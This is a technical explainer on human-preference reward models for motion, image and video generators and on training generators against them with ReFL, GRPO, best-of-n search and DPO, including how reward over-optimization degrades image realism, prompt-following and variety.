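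The FLAME column tests MotionCritic on clips from a generator that was absent from its training data and had learned from different motion data. MotionCritic's lead over the best older measure was almost as large as on MDM's clips. However, the test uses one person's judgments of 804 clips, so the true accuracy could easily be a few points higher or lower. When the training data was split by ranker, accuracy on FLAME's clips was 79.24%.

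MotionCritic also gave sensible scores to recordings of real people. The team sorted 1,190 clips from the HumanAct12 dataset into five groups by score, and five new volunteers compared clips from different groups. The volunteers' preferences followed the order of the scores, and the lowest group contained faulty recordings. HumanAct12 has enough faults that people in another test, with 120 pairs, preferred MDM's imitation 62.5% of the time and the recording only 15.8% of the time.

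A recording of a real movement can score low when the data leaves out an object the person was using. In AMASS, a larger collection of recordings, the clips with the lowest scores often seemed to defy gravity, mostly for this reason. For example, someone sitting on a chair appears to sit in midair if the chair is missing from the data.

The direction of the gap between two MotionCritic scores is more trustworthy than its size. When the model was right, the clip people preferred scored 4.75 points higher on average. The Bradley-Terry formula converts that gap to a 99% probability, but the model is right only 85% of the time. When it was wrong, the clip people rejected scored 1.84 points higher on average, which converts to 86%. Gaps of less than 0.73 points were more common among the errors (35%) than among the correct answers (9%). The team also warns against reading the score as a distance,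 because training on comparisons teaches the model only which of two movements is better. In a separate test with added noise, they found that a slight change to a natural movement can change the score steeply.

*HumanTracker* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar model, HumanScore, for simulated humanoid robots that copy recorded human movements. It was trained on about 12,000 pairs of clips, each up to five seconds long, which six doctoral researchers in robotics had compared. Each frame is described by 539 numbers, including the contacts and forces at the robot's feet. HumanScore agreed with people on 90.8% of the test pairs in which they had a preference, compared with 69% to 84% for the usual measures of error. Removing the measured contact data hurt performance most on ground-level movements such as kneeling and rolling. HumanScore's lead over the best older measure is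 about seven points, roughly half of MotionCritic's. One likely reason is that a robot's movement can be compared with the recording it copies, so plain measures of error work better than they do for a generator following a prompt.

Liu and colleagues report HumanScore on a scale from 0 to 100 by putting each raw score through the sigmoid. A score of 50 means an even chance of being preferred to a hypothetical clip with a raw score of zero. Since training fixes only the differences between raw scores, the zero point is partly arbitrary, and 50 does not mean "half as good as a person".

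### PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv3

Abdel Magid and colleagues list PickScore, ImageReward and the HPS series among the image reward models widely used in 2026. All of them start from a network already trained to relate images to text, so training on the rankings only has to adjust it.

Kirstain and colleagues built PickScore from CLIP, which has one network for text and another for images. Each produces a list of numbers, and the score measures how well the two lists match:

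$$s(x, y) = E_{\text{txt}}(x) \cdot E_{\text{img}}(y) \cdot T$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the image, the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results, and $T$ is a learned scaling factor. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, extended to ties with a target probability of 50%. Training took less than an hour on eight processors.

PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 60.8% for CLIP before this training. Kirstain and colleagues call this performance "superhuman" because their own friends and coworkers scored 68.0%. It is less impressive than it sounds, since each of those people had only their own taste to go by, while PickScore was trained on the choices of thousands of users. Kirstain and colleagues also noticed that PickScore often chose a more attractive picture than CLIP did, and that its choice sometimes followed the prompt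 less closely.

Xu and colleagues built ImageReward on BLIP, a network in which text and image features interact before a final part computes the score. The model matched the human preference in 65.14% of 6,399 test comparisons, almost exactly as often as two rankers agreed with each other (65.3%). A model could exceed that rate. If all pairs are equally hard, one that always predicted the majority's choice would match a single ranker about 78% of the time. Doubling ImageReward's training set from about 4,000 to 8,000 prompts raised its accuracy only from 64.71% to 65.14%.

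Ma and colleagues based HPSv3 on Qwen2-VL, a much larger model that can describe pictures and answer questions about them. HPSv3 outputs a mean score $\mu$ for each image and a standard deviation that shows how uncertain the score is. It calculates the probability of a preference by averaging the Bradley-Terry probability over all the scores the two images might have. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0, the higher-scoring image has a 73% chance of being preferred. If both standard deviations are 2, the chance falls to about 62%. This is meant to let the model make less confident predictions about hard pairs, so that rankers' mistakes harm its training less.

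Ma and colleagues compared the models on four sets of human choices:

| Model | ImageReward test set | Pick-a-Pic | HPD v2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, without training on rankings | 57.1% | 60.8% | 65.1% | 48.6% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 70.5% | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

ImageReward beats PickScore on ImageReward's dataset but loses by nine points on PickScore's. Each model has learned the preferences of particular rankers answering a particular question, and those preferences carry over only partly to other people. HPSv3 has the highest figures in the table, but its largest lead is on the dataset its developers collected.

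Most of HPSv3's advantage seems to come from the larger network. When Ma and colleagues trained the same network with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, accuracy on HPDv3 was 76.3%, only 0.6 points lower. A smaller version of Qwen2-VL trained with the new loss reached 66.3%. Adding the spread helped most on Pick-a-Pic, raising accuracy from 70.6% to 72.8%, possibly because choices by thousands of untrained users are less consistent than those of selected rankers.

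Reward models are more reliable for comparing whole generators than for comparing two images, because errors on individual images partly cancel out. Ma and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.94 between HPSv3's ranking of generators and the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. PickScore reached 0.81 and ImageReward 0.77.

### Uncertainty and disagreement look the same

If 60% of answers favour clip A over clip B, the best-fitting score gap is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or 0.41. The gap is the same whether every ranker is unsure and leans slightly towards A, or 60% of people firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B. Unsure rankers would be content with either clip, but if opinion is firmly divided, a generator that learns to make clips like A will give 40% of people the kind they reject.

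If 60% of answers favor A, either 60% of people firmly prefer A or each person chooses A with a probability of 60%. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two cases, because people with firm opinions would always repeat their first answer, while people who choose A with a probability of 60% would repeat theirs only 52% of the time. A dataset with one answer per person and no record of who gave it cannot distinguish them. HPSv3's spread does not help, because both cases produce the same mixture of labels.

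One remedy is to fit a separate score to each person. *Personalize at Test Time* does this for Pick-a-Pic's most active users, holding back 50 pairs from each to test the predictions. In a preliminary experiment with artificial preferences, the researchers used 100 pairs to estimate one set of personal weights. Few people will make that many comparisons before using an image generator, so the method suits regular users best.

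### Preferences that go round in a circle

Scores put samples in a single order, so if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A must score higher than C. People's preferences can break this rule, as *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with rock-paper-scissors.

Suppose clip A follows the prompt best, then B, then C. For smoothness the order is B, C, A, and for expressiveness it is C, A, B. Someone who prefers whichever clip is better on two of the three qualities will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. The same cycle appears in majority votes if three people each care about only one quality, a different one for each person, even though each person's own order is consistent. A Bradley-Terry model fits such answers best by giving all three clips the same score, which predicts 50% for every pair. A person asked for a full ranking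 cannot record a cycle, because they have to put the clips in order.

Hu and colleagues avoid scores by treating training as a game between an image generator and its own previous version. The generator is trained to make images that people would prefer to its opponent's. The game reaches a Nash equilibrium when no rival generator could win more than half the time. In the three-clip example, the generator does this by making each kind a third of the time. Equal scores would not penalize the generator for making only A, which loses to C.

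On several measures, their generators did better than those trained with earlier preference methods. But computing the exact target takes too much computation, so they replace it with a loss that has the same logistic shape as Bradley-Terry and uses only the winner of each pair. It is therefore unclear how much of a circular preference remains after training.

A reward model can also score different qualities separately. *MotionRFT* (Tan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes MotionReward, which gives a movement separate scores for its match to the prompt, human preference and how real it looks. The preference score is learned from MotionPercept's rankings with the usual loss. Separate scores show what a clip is good at, but the researchers add them up with fixed weights to train a generator, which puts clips in a single order again. The total depends heavily on those weights, which are 1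 for the match to the prompt and 0.002 for human preference. If preference gaps are similar to MotionCritic's, a typical gap of about 5 points would change the total by only 0.01, while the match score can add up to 1.

### When everyone agrees

If every ranker chooses A over B, the Bradley-Terry probability should be 100%, but no finite gap between their scores produces that. A gap of 5 gives 99.3%, a gap of 10 gives 99.995%, and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Many pairs have only one recorded answer, so the loss is calculated as if the choice were unanimous, even if a larger group would have split 60 to 40.

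Other pairs normally limit the gap, because the network has to give similar samples similar scores and some rankers will have chosen the other way. With little data, this limit is weak and the network can memorise the answers, as happened to the reward model that Sheng and colleagues trained on InstructMotion. They add that unbounded scores would overwhelm the penalty meant to keep a generator close to its starting point. Even with the much larger MotionPercept dataset, MotionCritic's widest gap on a test pair was 29.82 points, which corresponds to odds of about nine trillion to one. No group of 10 rankers could justify that much certainty.

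Developers limit overfitting in several ways. Xu and colleagues found that ImageReward overfitted quickly, so they froze some of BLIP's layers and trained only the rest. Kirstain and colleagues checked PickScore on separate data every 100 training steps and kept the version that predicted best. Ties help as well, since they pull scores together. For pairs that rankers called "similar", HumanScore uses the loss

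$$L_{\text{similar}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(s_A - s_B) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(s_B - s_A)$$

This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 0.81 for a gap of 1 and 1.55 for a gap of 3. It differs from PickScore's loss for ties only by a constant.

The actual vote shares could replace the two halves in this formula. If nine of ten rankers chose A, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would make the gap settle at about 2.2 instead of growing without limit. HPDv3 would suit this approach because many of its pairs have at least nine answers, but Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3 using only the winner of each pair.

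## Training a generator to raise the score

With a reward model, a developer can improve a generator without asking people about every new sample. One method uses the reward model to calculate how to change the generator's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Reinforcement learning instead uses trial and error, making samples that score well more likely. A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and search the generator's samples for one that scores well. Any of these methods can keep raising the score after people stop finding the samples better. This is reward over-optimization, which many researchers call reward hacking.

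### Sending the score's gradient back

A reward model is a neural network, so software can calculate how its score would change if any number in the sample changed slightly. The calculation can then continue back through the generator that made the sample, to the generator's weights. Suppose increasing one weight by 0.001 bends a figure's knee slightly further, which raises the score by 0.02. The slope of the score for that weight is 20, so training increases the weight. The gradient is the set of slopes for all the weights.

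Working back through every denoising step is difficult because there are so many, 1,000 in the text-to-motion model MDM. It takes a lot of memory, and the gradient can grow out of control. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* that DRaFT, which works back through the last few steps, becomes computationally demanding and unstable beyond five.

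ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced for images together with ImageReward, calculates the gradient through only one generation step. The generator runs most of its steps without tracking gradients. Near the end, it predicts the finished picture in a single step, the reward model scores that prediction, and the gradient passes back through that step. This step has to come late because predictions from very noisy pictures are inaccurate.

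The MotionCritic team adapted ReFL to movement in *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions*. They started with a version of MDM that had already had 350,000 training steps on the HumanAct12 recordings. Their algorithm repeats these steps for each batch of 64 recorded clips and action labels:

1. Update MDM once in the ordinary way, on the recorded clips.
2. Pick a random denoising step between 700 and 900.
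3. Draw fresh noise.
4. Denoise as far as the chosen step without tracking gradients.
5. Predict the finished movement from there in a single jump, this time tracking gradients.
6. Compute a KL loss, which penalises differences from the movement predicted in the previous round. (The first round has nothing to compare with and skips this.)
7. Score the predicted movement with MotionCritic and turn the score into a loss.
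8. Update MDM a second time to reduce both losses, and save the predicted movement for the next round.

The team chose steps 700 to 900 because the score of the emerging movement rises fastest there. They evidently count from the start of denoising, although the printed algorithm counts down from 1,000, which would put these steps early in the process. Their KL loss slows the generator's change from one round to the next but doesn't limit the total change, because it compares the generator with a reference that changes along with it, not with a frozen model.

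The loss in step 7 is meant to stop rewarding scores above 12, roughly the highest score of any HumanAct12 recording. Without this limit, training raised MDM's average score by inflating the scores of a few movements, and its overall quality fell. The paper gives the loss for a score $s$ as $-\sigma(12 - s)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Minimizing this loss would lower the score, so the minus sign is probably a misprint. Even without it, the loss is almost flat at MDM's starting scores, so the team's code may use a different function.

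The team tracked several measures during 800 rounds of this training:

| Round | MotionCritic score | Clips that match the action | FID | Variety within an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.64 | 98% | 0.13 | 2.15 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 98% | 0.14 | 2.46 |
| 400 | 2.54 | 98% | 0.11 | 2.63 |
| 600 | 2.78 | 98% | 0.18 | 2.42 |
| 700 | 3.45 | 92% | 0.54 | 2.43 |
| 800 | 2.73 | 88% | 0.50 | 3.04 |

The higher scores are weak evidence on their own, since MDM was trained to raise them, and the team warns against using MotionCritic as both training signal and measure. Better evidence comes from new volunteers, who compared clips from different stages of training and increasingly preferred the later ones. Jitter, twisting and floating became much rarer. The 800 rounds of training amounted to just 0.23% of MDM's original training. Extra training alone does not explain the gain, because 400 rounds without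 MotionCritic left the scores much lower.

After round 600, however, the share of clips showing the wrong action rose from 2% to 12%. The volunteers could not notice this because they did not see the prompts. The rankers whose answers trained MotionCritic had not seen them either. The greater variety at round 800 may come partly from these errors, since clips of the wrong action also add variety. Stopping at round 600 looks like the better choice, although the table covers only one run.

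### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs only the score, not its gradient, so the score can also come from something like a rule that counts objects. DDPO, a method from 2023, treats each denoising step as a decision that turns a noisy sample into a slightly cleaner one. The only reward is the score of the finished sample. Diffusion models can add a little fresh noise at every step, which makes it possible to calculate the probability of each decision. Training then makes decisions that led to high scores more likely and the others less likely. In *DanceGRPO*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that DDPO and similar methods became unstable with more than a small set of prompts.

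Most recent work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from the training of language models. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, adapted it to flow-matching models. These models normally add no noise after the start, so the same starting noise always leads to the same picture and there are no alternative moves to compare. Flow-GRPO adds fresh noise at each step and removes some of the old noise to compensate, which leaves the overall distribution of samples unchanged. With $t$ running from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished sample), the step is

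$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + \left[v - \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2(1-t)}\,(x_t - t\,v)\right]\Delta t + \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\epsilon$$

Here $v$ is the direction that the network predicts, $x_t - t\,v$ is its estimate of the original noise, $\epsilon$ is fresh noise, and $\sigma_t$ sets how much fresh noise is added. In the earlier example of a number going from −0.4 to 1.2, $v$ is 1.6, and an ordinary step of length 0.1 from the quarter-way point moves the number from 0 to 0.16. With Flow-GRPO's noise setting, the number lands at 0.20 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.38.

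For each prompt, the generator makes a group of $G$ samples, and the reward model gives them scores $s_1$ to $s_G$. GRPO turns each score into an advantage, which shows how far the sample lies above or below its group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{s_i - \mathrm{mean}(s_1, \dots, s_G)}{\mathrm{std}(s_1, \dots, s_G)}$$

Suppose four clips for one prompt have scores of 1.2, 0.2, −0.3 and −0.8. Their mean is 0.075 and their standard deviation is 0.74, so their advantages are 1.52, 0.17, −0.51 and −1.18. Training makes the moves that produced the first two clips more likely and those that produced the last two less likely.

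This formula suits scores learned from rankings because it uses only score differences within a prompt. But dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of those differences. If the four scores were a hundred times closer together, the advantages would be the same, and training would respond just as strongly to differences that may be reward model errors.

GRPO then adjusts the generator to maximise the average, over all samples and steps, of

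$$\min\left(\rho A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\right) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The ratio $\rho$ is the probability of a move under the current generator divided by its probability under the version that made the samples. Clipping removes the incentive to change that probability too far at once. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the term for the best clip grows from 1.52 to 1.82 as $\rho$ rises from 1 to 1.2, and then stops growing. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) points out that clipping has no effect if every update uses samples from the current generator, because $\rho$ is then always 1. The last term, the KL penalty, discourages the generator from moving away from the reference model, and $\beta$ is its weight.

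Liu and colleagues trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the reward model PickScore, using groups of 24 images. During training they ran 10 denoising steps per image instead of the usual 40. The images had blurred details and shifted colours but were good enough to compare with each other, and training ran more than four times as fast. The generator's average PickScore rose from 21.72 to 23.31.

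DanceGRPO is a general method for images and video, not a system for generating dance. Xue and colleagues chose the name to suggest a "harmonious dance" between GRPO and visual generation. They make 12 samples per prompt from the same starting noise, so the samples differ only because of noise added later. They leave out the KL penalty by default. They also compared several methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using a reward model from the HPS series as the training signal. The HPS score rose from 0.239 to 0.365 with DanceGRPO, 0.357 with ReFL, 0.297 with DDPO and 0.241 with direct preference optimization. These figures don't measure how good the pictures look.

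For video, Xue and colleagues report that DanceGRPO improved the motion quality of the generator HunyuanVideo by 181%. This figure also comes from the reward model used in training, whose score rose from 1.37 to 3.85. The percentage means little because such a scale has no fixed zero. In the human evaluation, which is more informative, artists consistently preferred the trained generators' output on 240 image prompts and two sets of 200 video prompts.

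Reinforcement learning is slow because each sample provides only one number, whereas a gradient contains a direction for every weight. In a comparison by Shen and colleagues, DanceGRPO needed 480 GPU hours and ReFL needed 16. GRPO is slow partly because it gives every denoising step the same credit for the final score, although early steps set the composition and late ones the details. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) surveys more than 200 follow-up papers, many of them about this credit problem. One method that addresses it, TreeGRPO, splits the denoising process into branches at certain steps and compares their scores, which made training 2.4 times as fast. Chen and colleagues applied GRPO to movement in EchoAvatar and compared it with direct preference optimization.

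### Searching without changing the weights

The simplest way to use a reward model is to generate $n$ samples and keep the one with the highest score, which researchers call best-of-$n$. The benefit of each additional sample shrinks quickly as $n$ grows. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of four samples is on average 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 is 1.8 above and the best of 100 is only 2.5 above.

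Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RewardDance*, tried a more elaborate search. RewardDance, like DanceGRPO, is a general image and video method, not a dance system. The search starts several images from different noise and drops the less promising ones along the way. With the largest reward model, it raised the image generator Seedream 3.0 from 74.1 to 80.5 out of 100 in people's ratings of how well its pictures matched the prompts. Training the generator with a reward model of that size raised it to 84.8. Training is also needed only once, while a search takes extra time for every picture.

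ReNO searches by adjusting the starting noise. It makes a picture, calculates how the score would change with each number in the noise, adjusts the noise and makes the picture again. Abdel Magid and colleagues give the update as

$$\epsilon \leftarrow \epsilon + \eta\,\nabla_{\epsilon}\left[K(\epsilon) + \lambda\,R(G(\epsilon, p),\, p)\right]$$

where $\epsilon$ is the starting noise, $p$ the prompt, $G$ the generator and $R$ the reward model. The term $K$ regularises the noise, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the score and $\eta$ is the size of the adjustment. ReNO works with generators that make a picture in one step, so the gradient has only a short way to travel. Optimizing the noise can produce a high-scoring picture that ignores the prompt, and it can change the apparent gender or ethnicity of the person shown.

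For movement, best-of-$n$ looks more promising than adjusting the noise. MotionCritic's score can jump when a movement changes only slightly, so its gradient is unreliable for making larger changes. Best-of-$n$ is less affected because it uses MotionCritic only to choose among finished clips.

### The best a generator can do under a KL penalty

A generator trained only to raise its score would do best by always making the highest-scoring sample. The KL penalty is supposed to prevent this. Suppose the reference model makes output $y$ with probability $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, and the reward model gives it the score $s(y)$. Training looks for the probabilities $p(y)$ that maximise

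$$\sum_y p(y)\,s(y) - \beta \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The first sum is the average score, and the second is the KL divergence from the reference model. To find the maximum, define

$$p^*(y) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{s(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{s(y)/\beta}$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

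$$s(y) = \beta \log\frac{p^*(y)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

If one puts this into the quantity to be maximised, the terms with $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel and leave

$$\beta \log Z - \beta \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p^*(y)}$$

The first part does not depend on $p$. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between $p$ and $p^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when they are equal. The best possible generator therefore produces each output $y$ with probability $p^*(y)$, which is the reference probability times $e^{s(y)/\beta}$, divided by the sum of these products over all outputs.

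Suppose a text-to-motion model can perform "a person waves" in three ways. The table shows the optimum for a large and a small $\beta$, and the result of picking the best of four samples from the reference model.

| Movement | Reference | Score | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.05$ | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One raised hand | 50% | 1.0 | 51% | 3% | 24% |
| Both arms overhead | 30% | 1.2 | 37% | 97% | 76% |
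| Small wave at the hip | 20% | 0.5 | 12% | 0.00005% | 0.2% |

With $\beta = 1$, all three movements remain common. With $\beta = 0.05$, almost every figure waves both arms overhead, even though the overhead wave scores only 0.2 points more than the raised hand. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap means 55% of people prefer the overhead wave and 45% prefer the raised hand. The small $\beta$ removes variety even though the reward model's scores are accurate. If the scores contain errors, a small $\beta$ magnifies them in the same way.

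Best-of-four narrows the choice less because best-of-$n$ can multiply an output's probability by at most $n$, while the factor $e^{s/\beta}$ has no fixed limit. In practice, training usually ends before it reaches the optimum, so the result depends on the number of training steps as well as $\beta$.

The penalty in Flow-GRPO is easy to compute because each denoising step samples from a bell curve around a predicted point, and the current generator and the reference model use curves of the same width. The KL divergence for each number in the sample is the squared distance between the two predictions, divided by twice the variance. If one model predicts 0.20 and the other 0.25, and the standard deviation is 0.38, the divergence is about 0.009.

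### When scores rise and samples get worse

Shen and colleagues tested whether people like the results of this training. They trained the image generator FLUX in several ways, all with the same HPS reward model. Ten trained annotators, supervised by three experts, then rated pictures for 500 prompts, with five ratings per prompt.

| Generator | HPS score | Rated excellent overall | Rated excellent for realism |
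|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before this training | 0.289 | 5.3% | 8.2% |
| Trained with ReFL | 0.298 | 3.1% | 5.5% |
| Trained with DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 4.7% | 8.3% |
| Trained with DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 3.7% | 5.3% |

All three methods raised the score, but none increased the share of excellent pictures. For DRaFT-LV, a variant of DRaFT, the drop in that share is small enough to be chance. DanceGRPO's pictures were often too glossy, with exaggerated highlights along edges. A picture can win a comparison through brighter colours and more detail and still not look real enough for the top rating, so this result does not necessarily contradict Xue's evaluation, in which artists preferred DanceGRPO's output. Each team also had its own method to promote, and Shen and colleagues wrote their own versions of ReFL and DRaFT-LV.

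The gloss comes from biases in the reward models. According to Shen and colleagues, the second HPS model gives higher scores to reddish pictures, PickScore to purple ones and ImageReward to overexposed ones, and such models also tend to give higher scores to smooth pictures with little detail. The last denoising steps determine colour and texture, so training on those steps exploits these biases most directly. Annotators picked out FLUX's pictures as oversaturated, too smooth or lacking in detail much more often when Shen and colleagues had trained it only on the last quarter of the noise levels than when they had trained it on the first quarter.

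Trained generators can also get worse at following the prompt. When Xue and colleagues trained FLUX on HPS alone, its HPS score rose from 0.304 to 0.372, but its pictures looked "oily" and its GenEval score fell from 0.659 to 0.561. GenEval tests whether a picture contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. The same kind of training raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 1.4, a much weaker generator, from 0.421 to 0.521, perhaps because even a crude signal helps a generator with so much room to improve.

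Loss of variety is harder to detect because reward models score one picture at a time. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without a KL penalty, the usual quality measures stayed level or improved, but all the pictures drifted towards a single style, and different random seeds gave nearly identical results for the same prompt. In an example from Xue and colleagues, different seeds produced much the same boy on a bicycle after training.

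### Repairs

Liu and colleagues tested the KL penalty by training with and without it. Two of their three training signals were rules, one for GenEval's tasks and one for the accuracy of text in the picture. They also report two automatic scores, DeQA (which measures visual quality) and ImageReward, for pictures made from a separate set of prompts.

| Training signal | KL penalty | Result on the trained task | DeQA | ImageReward |
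|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval rule | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval rule | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Written text | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Written text | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

With the penalty, the generator did almost as well on the trained task and kept its visual quality. For PickScore, the numbers hardly differed, but the penalty prevented the collapse into a single style. Training took longer, and some prompts still gave over-optimized pictures. Xue and colleagues saw little difference without the penalty, but they judged mainly by reward scores, which would not show a loss of variety.

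Xue and colleagues' remedy is to combine reward models. When they trained FLUX on HPS together with CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches its text, GenEval reached 0.687, higher than before training. The pictures looked more natural, and the HPS score still reached 0.343. Shen and colleagues object that this only balances one bias against another, since CLIP favours dark pictures and HPS favours oversaturated ones. But the GenEval result suggests that the combination also helps the model follow prompts. For video, Xue and colleagues also found that samples for the same prompt need the same starting noise, because different noise always led to reward hacking.

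Wu and colleagues argue for larger reward models. Their method, RewardDance, prompts a model that takes both text and images to judge whether one image is better than another for the same prompt, and uses the probability of the answer "yes" as the score. They trained versions with 1 to 26 billion parameters and used them to fine-tune generators with ReFL. Seedream 3.0's score for matching the prompt rose from 74.1 to 74.9 with the smallest version and to 84.8 with the largest. FLUX's score rose from 67.0 to 70.7 with the smallest and to 73.6 with the largest. When people compared the trained text-to-video generator with the original, its share of wins minus its share of losses was 28% with the smallest reward model and 49% with the largest.

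These are human judgments, so larger reward models clearly helped generators follow prompts. Wu and colleagues also say that larger models resolve reward hacking, but their evidence for this is much weaker. They note that scores still varied widely late in training with the 26-billion-parameter model, while the variation nearly vanished with the smallest models. But scores can vary because some prompts are harder than others, even if the generator always makes the same picture for a given prompt. A direct test would compare pictures made from the same prompt with different seeds, which they do not report. The image ratings also did not cover gloss or realism.

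SRPO, the method that Shen and colleagues propose, changes how training uses the score. It scores the same picture twice, once with a desired quality added to the prompt and once with an undesired one, and subtracts:

$$r(x) = f(x)\cdot(C_1 - C_2)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of numbers that the reward model computes from the picture, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the lists for the two prompts. Suppose a glossy picture scores 0.31 as a "realistic photo" and 0.30 as a "CG render" (computer graphics), while a natural one scores 0.29 and 0.25. The glossy picture has the higher ordinary score. A general bias towards gloss raises both of its scores, so subtracting the second from the first cancels the bias out. The relative reward is therefore 0.01 for the glossy picture and 0.04 for the natural one.

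SRPO also trains on early denoising steps. The program adds known noise to a finished picture, so it can recover the picture accurately even from a very noisy state. This change alone did not help, and only 3.9% of the pictures received the top overall rating. Adding the relative reward raised that share to 29.4%. The share with the top rating for realism rose to 38.9%, from 8.2% before training. The HPS score stayed at 0.289, even though people rated the pictures far more highly. Training took only 5.3 GPU hours.

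Part of this gain comes from choosing a better goal. Shen and colleagues trained FLUX towards realism and then asked people to rate realism, among other qualities, while the methods they compared it with were not directed towards realism. The approach also depends on what the reward model recognises. In the cyberpunk style, which is rare in the HPS training data, SRPO's pictures had grid-like patterns and received ratings close to those of the original FLUX. Shen and colleagues did not measure variety, so SRPO's pictures may still look too much alike.

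## Training a generator directly on preferred and rejected samples

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the generator directly on the preference pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) developed it for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They wanted to avoid fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning, which meant training several networks and generating new text throughout. DPO needs only the stored pairs, the generator and the reference model. Developers of movement, image and video generators have since adopted it with some changes.

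### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the formula for the best possible generator under a KL penalty, solved for the score:

$$s(y) = \beta \log\frac{p^*(y)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

$Z$ is a sum over every possible output, which nobody can compute for movements or images. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, and $Z$ is the same for both samples in a pair because they share a prompt. Subtracting the score of the rejected sample $l$ from that of the preferred sample $w$ therefore removes it:

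$$s(w) - s(l) = \beta \log\frac{p^*(w)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(w)} - \beta \log\frac{p^*(l)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(l)}$$

The last step replaces $p^*$ with $p_\theta$, the probabilities of the generator in training, and puts the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(w)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(w)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(l)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(l)}\right)$$

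Each term now works as a score, which is positive if the generator is more likely than the reference model to make that sample and negative if it is less likely.

In the earlier example, the reference text-to-motion model waves with one raised hand 50% of the time and with both arms overhead 30% of the time. A ranker prefers the overhead wave. Training starts from a copy of the reference model, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training then raises the overhead wave to 40% and lowers the raised hand to 42%, the two terms with $\beta = 1$ are log(0.40/0.30) = 0.29 and log(0.42/0.50) = −0.17. Their gap of 0.46 gives a preference probability of 61% and a loss of 0.49. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same change gives a gap of only 0.046 and a loss of 0.67, so the generator has to move much further from the reference model to reach the same preference probability.

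Each training step makes the preferred sample more likely and the rejected one less likely. As with a reward model, the pairs that the generator still gets wrong have the most weight. In this example, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.39. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weight could make a language model degenerate.

The loss depends only on the ratios, so it can fall even when the preferred movement becomes rarer. Suppose the overhead wave falls from 30% to 24% and the raised hand from 50% to 25%. The gap is 0.47 and the loss is again 0.49. The other 51% goes to movements that the ranker never compared, some of which may be worse than either of these.

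DPO also learns nothing about samples outside the stored pairs, whereas reinforcement learning keeps producing and scoring new ones. If the pairs came from a different generator, the reference model may rarely produce samples like them. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training the reference model on the preferred samples.

### Denoising error in place of probability

A token-by-token model gives the exact probability of any movement by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. A diffusion model does not give the exact probability of a picture, because that probability is the sum over countless paths through the denoising steps that can lead to it.

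Diffusion-DPO, the standard adaptation, therefore uses a bound on the probability that depends on the denoising error, as *Inversion-DPO* (2025) explains. The idea is that a model likely to generate a certain picture should also be good at restoring it from a noisy copy. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) sets out the steps. The program adds noise to the preferred and the rejected picture at a randomly chosen level. The generator and the reference model each predict the noise in both pictures, and the program computes the squared error $E$ of each prediction. The loss is

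$$L = -\log \sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{2}\left[\left(E_\theta^w - E_{\mathrm{ref}}^w\right) - \left(E_\theta^l - E_{\mathrm{ref}}^l\right)\right]\right)$$

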